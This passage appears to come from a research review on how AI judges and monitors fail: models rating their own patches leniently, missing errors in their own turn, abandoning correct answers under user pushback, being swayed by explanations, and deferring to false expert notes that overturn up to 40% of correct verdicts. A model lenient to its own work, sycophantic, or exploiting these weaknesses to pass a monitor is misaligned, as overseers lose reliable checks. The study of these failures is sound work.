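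Another LessWrong reader wondered whether the bias came from having the patch in the conversation twice. Repetition should have the same effect on another model's patch, so it cannot easily explain a gap that appears mainly with the judge's own patch.

Fixed examples can even suggest the opposite bias. When the ten ranked models judged the harmfulness of fixed responses to ethical questions, seven were harsher on average if the response appeared to be their own. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3. A developer who ran only this test could conclude that most models are too hard on themselves. However, the fixed computer-use scenarios did produce noticeable leniency, even though none of the judges had taken the actions.

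Models can sometimes tell when text in their own turn is not theirs. A judge that detects this has less reason to stay consistent with the text, so the text's real origin may matter. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a model that noticed missing spaces after punctuation in text placed in its turn and concluded that somebody might have inserted it.

This problem affects "confessions", a monitoring method in which a model reports on its own conduct after the fact. A LessWrong commenter who works on the method said that it uses the previous-turn format and asked whether models judge themselves more leniently than others in that format. After seeing the ratings for each pair of models, the commenter concluded that they do.

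### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* shows a similar effect without asking the model for a rating. Tsui placed the same error either in the model's unfinished reply or in the user's message, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's reply already contains "The answer is 3". The model ends its turn without correcting the error. When the same sentence appears in the user's message, the model explains that the answer is 2. The benchmark also includes grade-school maths solutions with inserted mistakes and solutions to harder problems with mistakes a model actually made.

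The blind spot is the proportion of a model's accuracy that disappears when the error moves into its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models that do not use extended reasoning was 64.5% over all three datasets. Lack of knowledge cannot explain this gap, because the models corrected the same errors when the user appeared to have made them.

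Unlike in judging, nobody in the experiment asks the model to check anything. Moving the error into the user's message changes its apparent author but also starts a new turn, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to "conversational role" and not to authorship.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, even though the mistake stayed in the model's own turn. On the grade-school problems, it raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%, not far below the 88.1% reached when the error was in the user's message. But every problem contained an error, so a model that always reconsidered could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In Huang and colleagues' tests, some initial answers were correct, and accuracy fell when the models reconsidered.

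Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which mostly present polished answers and rarely show a writer correcting a mistake. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained for extended reasoning had little or no blind spot.

That last result seems to conflict with the finding that more reasoning did not reduce self-attribution bias, but the two may involve different kinds of errors. A reasoning model can catch an inserted mistake while it is still working on the answer, whereas a judge that rates its own finished patch is looking for mistakes that its reasoning already missed.

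Tsui's results for models' own errors support this explanation. When models with 7–8 billion parameters saw their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, they corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them, though larger models may do better. The 64.5% average applies to errors that a model can usually recognise, and many of its real errors are not of that kind.

### Rebuttals in a follow-up turn

Where someone else's answer appears in the conversation matters too. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions on subjects such as logic, medicine and everyday knowledge. They paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model, including its reasoning, and ensured the conflicting answer was right whenever the original was wrong. In one condition, the conflicting answer came as a follow-up message from the user. In the other, the model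 saw the question and both answers in a single message and chose between them.

| Average over eight models | Follow-up message | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the conflicting answer | 56% | 44% |
| Chose it when the original answer was right | 45% | 31% |
| Chose it when the original answer was wrong | 66% | 56% |

Seven of the eight models abandoned their answers more often in the follow-up condition, although the difference for DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically significant. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest difference, abandoning 80% of its right answers after a follow-up message and 43% in a side-by-side comparison. Only GPT-4o mini switched more often in the side-by-side comparison.

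The average difference is mostly that the models were stricter about accepting the conflicting answer in the side-by-side comparison. If choosing that answer counts as the "yes" response, the averages in the table give a d' (sensitivity) of about 0.54 for the follow-up message and 0.64 for the side-by-side comparison, while c (response bias) moves from −0.15 to 0.18. The models gave up fewer right answers in the side-by-side comparison but also accepted fewer valid corrections. If equal numbers of the original answers were right and wrong, final accuracy would be about 62% in the side-by-side comparison and 61% after a follow-up message.

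The wording of the message had a larger effect than its position. When the user asserted the conflicting answer ("The answer should be C"), models switched 84.5% of the time and abandoned 75.7% of their correct answers. When asked more formally to assess the same answer without any reasoning, they switched 24.1% of the time. That figure rose to 43.3% when the request included part of the other model's reasoning and to 56.1% when it included all of it.

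This yielding to the user is sycophancy, and it can work against self-attribution bias. A model that favours its own turn should defend its answer, and models do hold on to an answer they can see. In one experiment from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models changed their answer 17.2% of the time when their first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. An objection from the user makes them more likely to change it. When a judge reviews its own patch in a coding session, both biases favour approval if the user has praised the patch. If the user has called it broken, the biases conflict, and the judge may reject sound work.

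### The same model in a new context

In these tests, avoiding self-attribution bias did not require a different model. GPT-5 achieved its AUROC of 0.99 when rating its own patches in a fresh context. The researchers also reported on LessWrong that models showed minimal systematic leniency towards their own code, compared with other models' code, when nothing in the conversation suggested who wrote it.

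Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign that models defend their own drafts. They collected 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write entirely in capitals, and used a program to confirm that a proposed edit fixed the fault. The model that had written the draft, still in its original conversation, rejected 15.3% of these edits. Another model in a new conversation rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7).

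However, the fresh judge always came from a different model family, and some families rejected far more edits than others, so the comparison mixes the effect of the context with that of the model. The task may also hide the bias, because when a user proposes an edit, a tendency to agree with the user could cancel out a tendency to protect the draft.

The evidence for the bias also has gaps. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple prompts and did not test agents over many turns or after software had condensed a long transcript. In those settings, the bias could be weaker if the judge no longer treats a patch from hours earlier as its own work, or stronger if many later steps build on that patch. The models in all these experiments on position date from 2025 or earlier.

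Asking for a review in the same session is simple and saves computation, because the provider can reuse what it has already stored for the conversation. Khullar and colleagues think this approach probably makes monitoring worse. Their alternative is to copy the transcript and the action into a new context. This is an informed read rather than a cold one, because the judge still sees how the producer arrived at its work. If self-attribution bias comes from the action's position in the conversation, copying should remove it without hiding anything from the judge.

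## Judging the same answer with and without its explanation

If the producer's explanation itself leads judges to approve wrong work, only a cold read removes the problem, because a transcript copied into a new context still includes the explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations have this effect by showing 14 judge models the same answers with and without them. The judges approved more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, but they also approved more correct ones, and on average they became no worse at telling the two apart.

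### The explanation experiment

The judges were multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, but not the answer key. It rated the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and Cai and colleagues counted the last two ratings as approval. The images were charts, medical images and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. The proposed answers came from GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, which got 84 of the 180 questions right and 96 wrong.

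Only the explanation changed between conditions. One question, for example, asked which country on a chart had the second-lowest GDP per person at the end of the period, and the proposed answer was Ethiopia. The answer came in one of six forms:

- No explanation: the answer alone.
- Plain: a justification written after the answer, which points out that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's ends just above it.
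- Chain of thought: the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote on its way to the answer.
- Persuasive: the same reasoning rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques.
- Vacuous: a fixed paragraph about examining the image carefully and weighing all the relevant factors, which never mentions a country or a number.
- Mismatched: the reasoning for a different question of the same type, in this case about the burden of disease in Tajikistan.

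| Explanation | False approval rate (%) | True approval rate (%) | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 76.7 | – | – |
| Plain | 70.3 | 87.4 | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 71.4 | 88.3 | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 70.1 | 87.4 | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous | 54.5 | 74.9 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 25.5 | 46.0 | +0.95 | +0.05 |

The rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain explanation, 13.8 with a chain of thought and 12.5 with a persuasive explanation, so deliberate persuasion added nothing to an ordinary justification. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each of the 41 techniques had produced, and these ratings did not correlate with the fall in rejections. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive wording raised judges' scores for wrong maths solutions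 by up to 8%, but those solutions already contained their reasoning. A developer who removes only the persuasive language from a producer's notes would probably leave most of the effect.

The result also held when Gemini 3 Flash wrote both the answers and the reasoning. Eight judges rejected 42.2% of its wrong answers without the reasoning and 29.5% with it. Adding three turns of unrelated conversation before the judging prompt made almost no difference: five judges' average rejection rate for wrong answers went from 46.4% to 45.1%. This fits the earlier evidence that a conversation's content matters more than its length.

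### What the vacuous explanation controls for

Adding an explanation gives the judge both text that looks like reasoning and reasons to believe this particular answer. The reasoning-like text alone might make a judge more lenient, if it treats any explained answer as more trustworthy. The vacuous condition adds only that kind of text, and it slightly lowered the false approval rate. The rise under the plausible explanations must therefore come largely from their claims about the answer.

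The vacuous condition also shows how often a verdict changes when the explanation gives no reasons for the answer. Such changes can occur because Cai and colleagues shuffled the order of the four ratings and because some models vary from one run to the next. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, 10% were approved with the vacuous text and 36–39% with a plausible explanation. The reasons given for the answer thus account for roughly 26–29 points of these reversals. Without the control, all 36–39 points could be mistakenly attributed to them. With a plausible explanation, 23% of the answers went all the way from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", compared with 7% with the vacuous one.

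The vacuous text is an imperfect control because human raters gave it 1.96 out of 5 for coherence, compared with an average of 4.54 for the chain-of-thought and persuasive explanations. If judges distrust an evasive paragraph, their distrust could hide a small benefit from having any explanation at all.

A bad explanation can lead judges to reject a correct answer. With mismatched reasoning, they rejected 54.0% of the correct answers, up from 23.3% with no explanation. The judges were asked whether the answer was right, but they were partly grading the explanation. A cold read would keep a muddled explanation from hurting a correct answer, and would also keep a good explanation from helping a wrong one.

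That protection works only if the explanation can be separated from the output. In a research report or a legal memo, the argument is the output, so a judge has to read it. When the researchers merged the answer and explanation into a single open-ended response, plausible explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20–23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 in the main format.

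### A stricter judge, not a better one

All three kinds of plausible explanation moved the criterion (c) towards approval, and the 95% intervals exclude zero. Twelve of the 14 judges moved in that direction. Average sensitivity (d') barely changed, and its intervals include zero. Sensitivity rose for seven or eight judges, depending on the explanation, and fell for the others. A cold read, which hides the explanation, would reverse the shift in c, so these judges would be stricter but about as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

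Whether the extra strictness is worthwhile again depends on the producer's error rate. Hiding a plain explanation prevents 12.7 false approvals per 100 wrong answers and causes 10.7 false rejections per 100 correct ones, so it raises accuracy only when more than about 46% of the answers are wrong. In this experiment 53% were wrong, and showing the explanations lowered accuracy by less than two points. For a producer that is right nine times out of ten, the same rates imply that hiding the explanation would lower accuracy by about eight points. Hiding it would then be worthwhile only if a false approval were roughly eight times as harmful as a false rejection.

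The unchanged average d' is only limited evidence that explanations don't affect judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With plain explanations, the interval for the change runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide given that the judges' rejection rates imply an average d' of only about 0.6 to begin with. The questions were hard, and the average judge answered just 52.1% of them correctly itself. That helps explain both the low d' and why the judges approved 57.6% of the wrong answers without seeing any explanation, since a cold read can't reveal errors that a judge lacks the ability to detect.

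Cai and colleagues found the same pattern on a set of questions about objects in everyday photographs, where the judges were more capable. On average, twelve judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers with no explanation and 57.5% with a plain one, while the share of correct answers they rejected fell from 13.7% to 4.0%. These averages give a d' of about 1.7 without the explanation and 1.9 with it, so here too there is no sign that the explanations made judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

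Persuasive explanations could also mislead judges that knew the right answer. In a third set, GPT-5.4 mini deliberately wrote wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The average judge could answer 93.2% of these questions correctly, but persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate from about 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly on its own, yet its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 points. Because every proposed answer in this set was wrong, the result can't show whether c or d' changed.

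### Judges that resisted

Plausible explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 20 points on average for the eight open-weight judges, and by 4–13 points for four of the six proprietary judges. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7% when the answers came with explanations. Its criterion moved by the same small amount with vacuous text as with plausible reasons, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect. GPT-5.6 Luna improved more, from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, and its d' rose by 0.22 to 0.50. But its d' also rose by 0.29 with the vacuous text, so useful reasons can't account for all of the gain. On the photograph questions, however, Luna rejected slightly fewer wrong answers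 with an explanation than without.

General ability doesn't predict which judges will resist being swayed by explanations. Gemini 3 Flash answered more of the main questions correctly than any other judge (73.9%, against 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro), yet explanations lowered its rate of rejecting wrong answers by 8–10 points.

Cai and colleagues ran the proprietary judges at the lowest reasoning setting available, and judges that reason for longer might be less swayed by explanations. A smaller test gives little support for this. When six open-weight judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, a plain explanation raised their average rating of wrong answers by 11.5 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 14.1 without the reasoning. But reasoning also made these judges rate wrong answers higher even without an explanation, so explained wrong answers averaged 73.4 with reasoning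 and 69.6 without it.

Judges that reason at length may also have the opposite problem, where the answer biases their reading of the explanation. According to *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), reasoning models often evaluate a solution by solving the problem themselves and checking whether the answers match. If they do, the models tend to miss flawed steps or invent a justification for them. Such a judge may depend less on the producer's argument when it decides whether an answer is right, but it is a poor check on the argument.

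### Warning the judge instead of hiding the explanation

If the explanation mainly changes how strict the judge is, an instruction might correct for it. Cai and colleagues tested five such instructions, each a single sentence in the judge's prompt, on ten judges that saw persuasive explanations.

| Condition | False approval rate (%) | True approval rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.8 | 77.5 |
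| Explanation, no extra instruction | 75.6 | 88.7 |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 69.6 | 85.7 |
| Determine your own answer first | 72.5 | 86.7 |
| The explanation may bias you | 74.7 | 88.3 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 74.8 | 88.8 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 75.8 | 88.2 |

The two warnings and the request for a summary had almost no effect. Asking for conservative judgement worked best, but it reversed less than two-fifths of the rise in false approvals. The average rates in every row correspond to a d' of about 0.5, so the successful instructions had the same kind of effect as hiding the explanation, only weaker. The effect also varied by judge. The conservative instruction raised the rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B but lowered it by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5 8B.

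Telling judges to determine their own answer first may deserve a better test, because the prompt let them output only the letter of their chosen rating. This left them little room to work anything out.

### Long reasoning in text-only tasks

These judges had to compare a written argument with an image, and a model that relies too heavily on text could be unusually easy to sway. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, ran a similar comparison without images. Ten judges assessed answers by Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, first alone and then with the full reasoning that led to them. Only 23.2% of the 500 answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, were correct.

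Tu and colleagues give each kind of mistake as a share of all answers. Dividing by the number of wrong or correct answers produces the approval rates used here, shown for three of the judges:

| Judge and what it saw | False approval rate (%) | True approval rate (%) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, answer only | 50 | 84 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 86 | 96 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answer only | 45 | 91 | 1.49 |
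| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 23 | 75 | 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer only | 29 | 91 | 1.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 8 | 56 | 1.59 |

The weaker judge became far more lenient when it saw the reasoning, as most of the multimodal judges had. The two stronger judges became stricter, so a cold read would increase their false approvals. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was 84.0% with the reasoning and 75.8% without it, because strictness improves accuracy when three-quarters of the answers are wrong.

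The kind of reasoning may explain the difference. The explanations in the multimodal experiment were short and argued for one answer, whereas Qwen3 8B's reasoning included its doubts. When asked what year Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3 8B answered 1958 after noting that some sources might give 1957, the correct year. A capable judge can use such a remark to reject the answer, but a judge that routinely treats hesitation as a warning will also reject some correct answers. Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, made every judge, including the strong ones, approve more answers.

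On Natural Questions, d' was lower with the reasoning for all ten judges, falling from about 1.3 to 1.0 on average. This is some evidence that a cold read can make a judge better and not merely stricter. It is not strong evidence, because all ten judges assessed the same 116 correct answers, and a few unusual ones could affect every result. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, d' fell for six of the nine judges with usable figures and rose for three. (The published figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on that dataset partly repeat another judge's.)

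A judge's accuracy can rise even as it approves more wrong answers. On an easier test of grade-school maths, where 94% of the answers were correct, seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%. With the reasoning, it approved 99% of all answers. It rejected almost no correct answers, but it approved 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 without the reasoning.

As in the mismatched condition, judges were less likely to approve answers when the reasoning had defects. When Tu and colleagues put four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1's approval rate fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. In that sample, 44.8% of the answers were correct, so the judge rejected nearly all of the correct ones.

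The researchers also had the Qwen models judge their own answers immediately after producing them. Qwen3 8B approved 61.4% of its answers in this setting, compared with 61.7% when it acted as an outside judge and saw the same kind of answer and reasoning, and 53.7% when it didn't see the reasoning. Showing the reasoning therefore raised approval, while the model's role as author made almost no difference. Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that authorship clearly affected judgments of code. None of the judges could reason before giving a verdict, so this test has the same limitation as the multimodal one.

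*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that judges falsely approved more agent work when the agent's reasoning was misleading, but recognized fewer real successes when all reasoning was removed.

### How explanations move human and model ratings

Explanations sway people too. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, compared people with 17 language models on 100 common-sense questions. For each question, the researchers took the correct answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each. People and models then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table averages the results over the study's two question sets.

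| Raters | Correct answer, no argument | Correct answer, argument for it | Wrong answer, no argument | Wrong answer, argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.23 | 3.88 | 2.38 | 2.84 |
| OpenAI models | 4.15 | 4.40 | 2.25 | 3.21 |
| Other models | 3.58 | 3.95 | 2.42 | 3.29 |

An argument for a wrong answer made it seem more plausible to both people and models, but the effect on models was about twice as large. An argument for a correct answer raised the models' ratings but made people less confident, perhaps because arguing that something obvious is "plausible" suggests there is room for doubt. The length of the argument made little difference. Like the vacuous condition, this suggests that the amount of text is not what sways a judge.

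The gap between ratings of correct and wrong answers shrank for all three groups, from 1.85 to 1.04 points for people and from 1.90 to 1.20 for the OpenAI models. The raters seem to have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, rather than just more or less strict. As with the patch ratings, some of the narrowing among the models could be because ratings can't go above the top of the scale, but that can't explain why people lowered their ratings of correct answers.

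Plausibility also differs from correctness. Palta and colleagues give the example of a dropped glass, which will normally break but could bounce on a trampoline. A rater who scores "it bounces" higher after reading about the trampoline hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but a judge that approves a misreading of a chart has made one.

The researchers also showed raters the arguments for and against an answer together. The models' average ratings returned close to their level without any argument, but the gap between correct and wrong answers remained smaller than it had been. For the OpenAI models, the gap was 1.12 points, slightly smaller than with the favourable argument alone, because the opposing arguments lowered the ratings of correct answers while wrong answers still had part of the increase from the favourable arguments.

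## Judging after seeing another reviewer's verdict

Unlike an explanation, another reviewer's verdict gives a judge no reasons to check against the work. Judges in working systems often see such verdicts, for example in a note from a human reviewer or a label from a cheaper model that screened the work first. A judge that can run the code and inspect the files itself should have little need of them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges ignore a verdict that their own evidence contradicts, and found that they often don't. One false sentence about an expert's opinion overturned between 11% and 38% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model.

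### A false note from an expert

Each judge received the full record of an agent's work and tools for running code, querying databases and inspecting files. It had to investigate and decide whether the agent had completed the task. Automatic checks determined the correct answer. The judge always saw the agent's record, so none of the evaluations were cold reads, and the experiment isolates the effect of adding another reviewer's verdict.

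In the uncued arm, the judge assessed each run three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. In the cued arm, it assessed the run three more times with a note in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the task. The note always contradicted the judge's uncued verdict. It described an earlier review in which a domain expert had found some requirements unmet, if the judge had passed the run, or every requirement met, if the judge had failed it.

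The harmful flip rate is the share of correct uncued verdicts that became wrong with the note. The helpful flip rate is the share of wrong uncued verdicts that became right. The table pools about 980 runs from five datasets. Three are the database, file and web-research tasks from AJ-Bench, a benchmark for judges with tools, and the other two are Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

| Judge | Harmful flips (%) | Helpful flips (%) | Accuracy without the note (%) | Accuracy with the note (%) |
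|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38 | 65 | 76.3 | 62.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 | 42 | 70.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 46 | 72.1 | 67.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 33 | 74.7 | 75.1 |

The most accurate judge became the least accurate after seeing another reviewer's verdict. The paper's headline figure is that judges overturned "up to 40%" of their correct verdicts, which matches Opus 4.7's average over the five datasets. Some individual results were worse. For example, Qwen3-235B reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on the database tasks.

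Sonnet 4.6's resistance to the note may have come partly from judging its own runs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the note overturned 3% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and 37% of Opus 4.7's. On AJ-Bench, where other agents had done the tasks, Sonnet 4.6's rates were 10–27%, still below Opus 4.7's 36–48%.

Brown and colleagues didn't run the judges a second time without a note, so we can't tell how many verdicts would have changed anyway. Some would have, as the vacuous explanations in Cai and colleagues' experiment showed. This matters most for a weaker note that Brown and colleagues also tried, in which someone admits to having only skimmed the run but thinks the agent might not have finished. Averaged over judges and datasets, that note overturned 11% of correct verdicts, and chance could account for part of that. The expert's note overturned 31% on the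 same measure, and chance can't explain the difference between the two notes.

### Finding the evidence and then deferring

In one run, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge checked the number of new records, their ID numbers, the fields that had to be left empty and a sample of individual records, then passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, it ran much the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then deferred to the expert and failed the run with 70% confidence.

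Brown and colleagues had three models compare each harmful flip with the same judge's uncued run and sort it into one of three categories. In over-trust, the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. In hallucination, it invents evidence or a requirement to support the note. In under-investigation, it stops at the first sign that the note is right. Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful flips by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet 4.6, while the two open-weight judges' failures were spread more widely across the categories. Three people sorted 97 of the flips without seeing the models' labels. They put 73% under over-trust and classified 9 as hallucination, compared with the models' 26.

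Over-trust can be subtler than open deference. In a web-research task, an agent listed an instrument at the Metropolitan Museum as a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, which is one kind of huqin. The uncued judge let this pass as a minor inaccuracy. The cued judge found the same facts but failed the answer for misidentifying the instrument. A note can influence a judge more when the standard is vague, and here either reading is defensible. The uncued judge also failed the answer in one of its three attempts.

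The two Claude judges flipped more often in runs where they investigated for longer, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling such a judge to look harder won't fix the problem. But they didn't assign the length of the investigations, so the correlation could arise even if extra checking helps, because ambiguous runs take longer to check and are also easier to interpret the way the note does. The open-weight judges flipped less often when they investigated for longer.

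### False claims of failure and of success

Only one direction of deference leads a judge to approve wrong work. The next table separates the two, pooling the four judges.

| Dataset | Correct passes turned into fails (%) | Correct fails turned into passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench, database tasks | 61 | 34 |
| AJ-Bench, web research | 53 | 14 |
| AJ-Bench, file tasks | 50 | 18 |
| Terminal-Bench | 28 | 5 |
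| SWE-bench Verified | 21 | 36 |

A false claim of failure did more damage than a false claim of success on four of the five datasets. A judge that defers to a reviewer is therefore not necessarily lenient. Hiding earlier verdicts will lower the false approval rate if most of those verdicts are approvals, and raise it if most are rejections.

SWE-bench Verified, the exception, is also the dataset closest to ordinary code review. Brown and colleagues suggest that its runs usually contain passing tests, which make a judge harder to persuade to change a pass to a fail. They also mention that the judges may have seen this widely used benchmark in training. Whatever the reason, someone using a judge on patches should worry more about false approvals than the other four rows suggest.

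In signal-detection terms, notes that always favor the same verdict mostly shift the criterion. Notes that favor "pass" for some outputs and "fail" for others, regardless of quality, are worse because they shift the criterion at random from one output to the next, which lowers d'.

### What makes a note persuasive

To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of seven or nine possible kinds of error. They then measured how many of the unmarked kinds it would mark once a note mentioned them.

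A note stating that the errors were present led the judge to mark 65% of the remaining kinds of error, compared with 22% when the note flagged the same errors but asked the judge to verify them. The rate was 80% when the note was attributed to a domain expert, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier judge model. Replacing "definitely" with "possibly" cut it from 62% to 22%. The note had the most influence in the system prompt (77%) or in a user message at the end (66%), and less in an assistant turn (43%).

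These figures measure influence, not error, because there is no answer key listing the kinds of error in each run. They still suggest a compromise in which a reviewer who suspects a fault tells the next judge where to look without revealing their conclusion.

The earlier verdict a judge sees can be a score instead of a written opinion. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) showed judges a random score below the acceptance threshold and presented it as the result of a previous review round. It reports that such scores compromise the judge's independence. This situation is common in software that sends work back for revision until a judge accepts it, since a simple system may keep the old score in the prompt.

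### Whether to calibrate the judge or blind it

Brown and colleagues tried four defences on Sonnet 4.6. The first was a one-line warning that any stated verdict might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion.

| Defence | Harmful flips (%) | Helpful flips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 30 |
| One-line warning | 5 | 12 |
| A guide distilled from the judge's past runs | 8 | 13 |
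| A checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 16 | 19 |
| A second pass that overturns unsupported fails | 16 | 29 |

The starting rates differ from Sonnet 4.6's 11% and 33% in the main experiment, so the changes are more informative than the levels. Overall, the warning would do more good than harm. Brown and colleagues stress that it reduced the rate of helpful flips more than the rate of harmful ones, by 18 percentage points against 13, but these are percentages of different groups. Sonnet 4.6 was right about three-quarters of the time without a note, so in 100 verdicts the warning would prevent about ten harmful flips and four or five helpful ones.

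Cai and colleagues warned their judges about explanations, but the warnings had almost no effect. Brown and colleagues' warning may have worked better because a judge with tools has its own evidence to rely on. Another possible reason is that Brown and colleagues knew exactly what kind of statement their warning had to counter. They acknowledge that it would probably work less well against an influence nobody had foreseen.

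They conclude that the remedy is "calibration, not censorship", meaning that a judge should see earlier verdicts but credit them only when its own investigation confirms them. Their best evidence is that 33% of the helpful flips came from a new and decisive check. In one case, an agent claimed a film director's published list of favourites included *Fanny and Alexander*. When the website blocked the page, the uncued judge assumed the claim was true, while the cued judge found an archived copy and saw that the film wasn't on the list. Another 38% of the helpful flips came from rereading evidence the judge already had, and 29% came from plain deference to a note that happened to be right.

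A defender of cold reads can answer that the experiment guaranteed those benefits, because the note always contradicted the judge and so was right whenever the judge was wrong. Even so, three of the four judges became less accurate, and the fourth barely changed. The extra check in the film example needed a prompt to look again, which a developer can give without including a verdict.

The defender's better argument is that deference hides disagreement. If an expert marks a run as failed and a cold judge passes it, the developer can see the disagreement and investigate, but if the judge has read the expert's opinion and deferred to it, the developer sees two reviewers who agree.

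The same feature of the design also counts against blinding, because it made the expert remarkably bad. The note was right only where the judge was wrong, which was 24–30% of the runs. Suppose that a reviewer disagrees with the judge. Showing the judge that reviewer's verdict raises accuracy if the reviewer is right in more than this share of the disagreements:

harmful flip rate ÷ (harmful flip rate + helpful flip rate)

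With the rates in the first table, the threshold is about 25% for Sonnet 4.6, 34% for Qwen3-235B, 37% for Opus 4.7 and 41% for GPT-OSS-120B. A reviewer exactly as accurate as the judge would be right in half of their disagreements, which is above all four thresholds. The calculation assumes that the flip rates would be the same for a real reviewer's mistakes, but they could be higher if the judge is also more easily confused by the runs that the reviewer gets wrong.

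So a competent reviewer's opinion is worth using. Brown and colleagues did not compare putting it in the judge's prompt with combining the two verdicts afterwards, and which works better remains an open question.

### The discussion behind an answer

Some systems have several agents discuss a question before one of them gives the final answer. A judge that reads the discussion sees several opinions, which may conflict. Guerra and colleagues tested how seeing the discussion affects a judge's ratings. An agent answered a question, read six simulated responses from named people, and answered again. The six responses were all correct, all wrong, or evenly split. Judges then rated the agent's final answer from 1 to 5, once without the discussion and once with it.

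The researchers summarised each judge's reaction in one coefficient, γ (gamma). Their statistical model predicts a rating from this quantity:

α(θ − β) + γd

Here θ is the quality of the answer, α is how strongly the judge responds to quality, and β is how severe the judge is. The last term applies only when the judge sees the discussion. In it, d is +1 if all six peers were correct, 0 if they were split and −1 if they were all wrong. A positive γ means the judge rates an answer higher after seeing correct peers and lower after seeing wrong ones. A negative γ means the reverse.

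| Judge | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.17 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

Mistral's coefficient on TruthfulQA, +0.64 in log-odds, means that six correct peers multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.9, and six wrong peers divided them by the same amount. For Gemma, six correct peers multiplied the odds by about 0.7. The coefficients for the two OpenAI models come from separate calculations, so only their signs can be compared with the rest.

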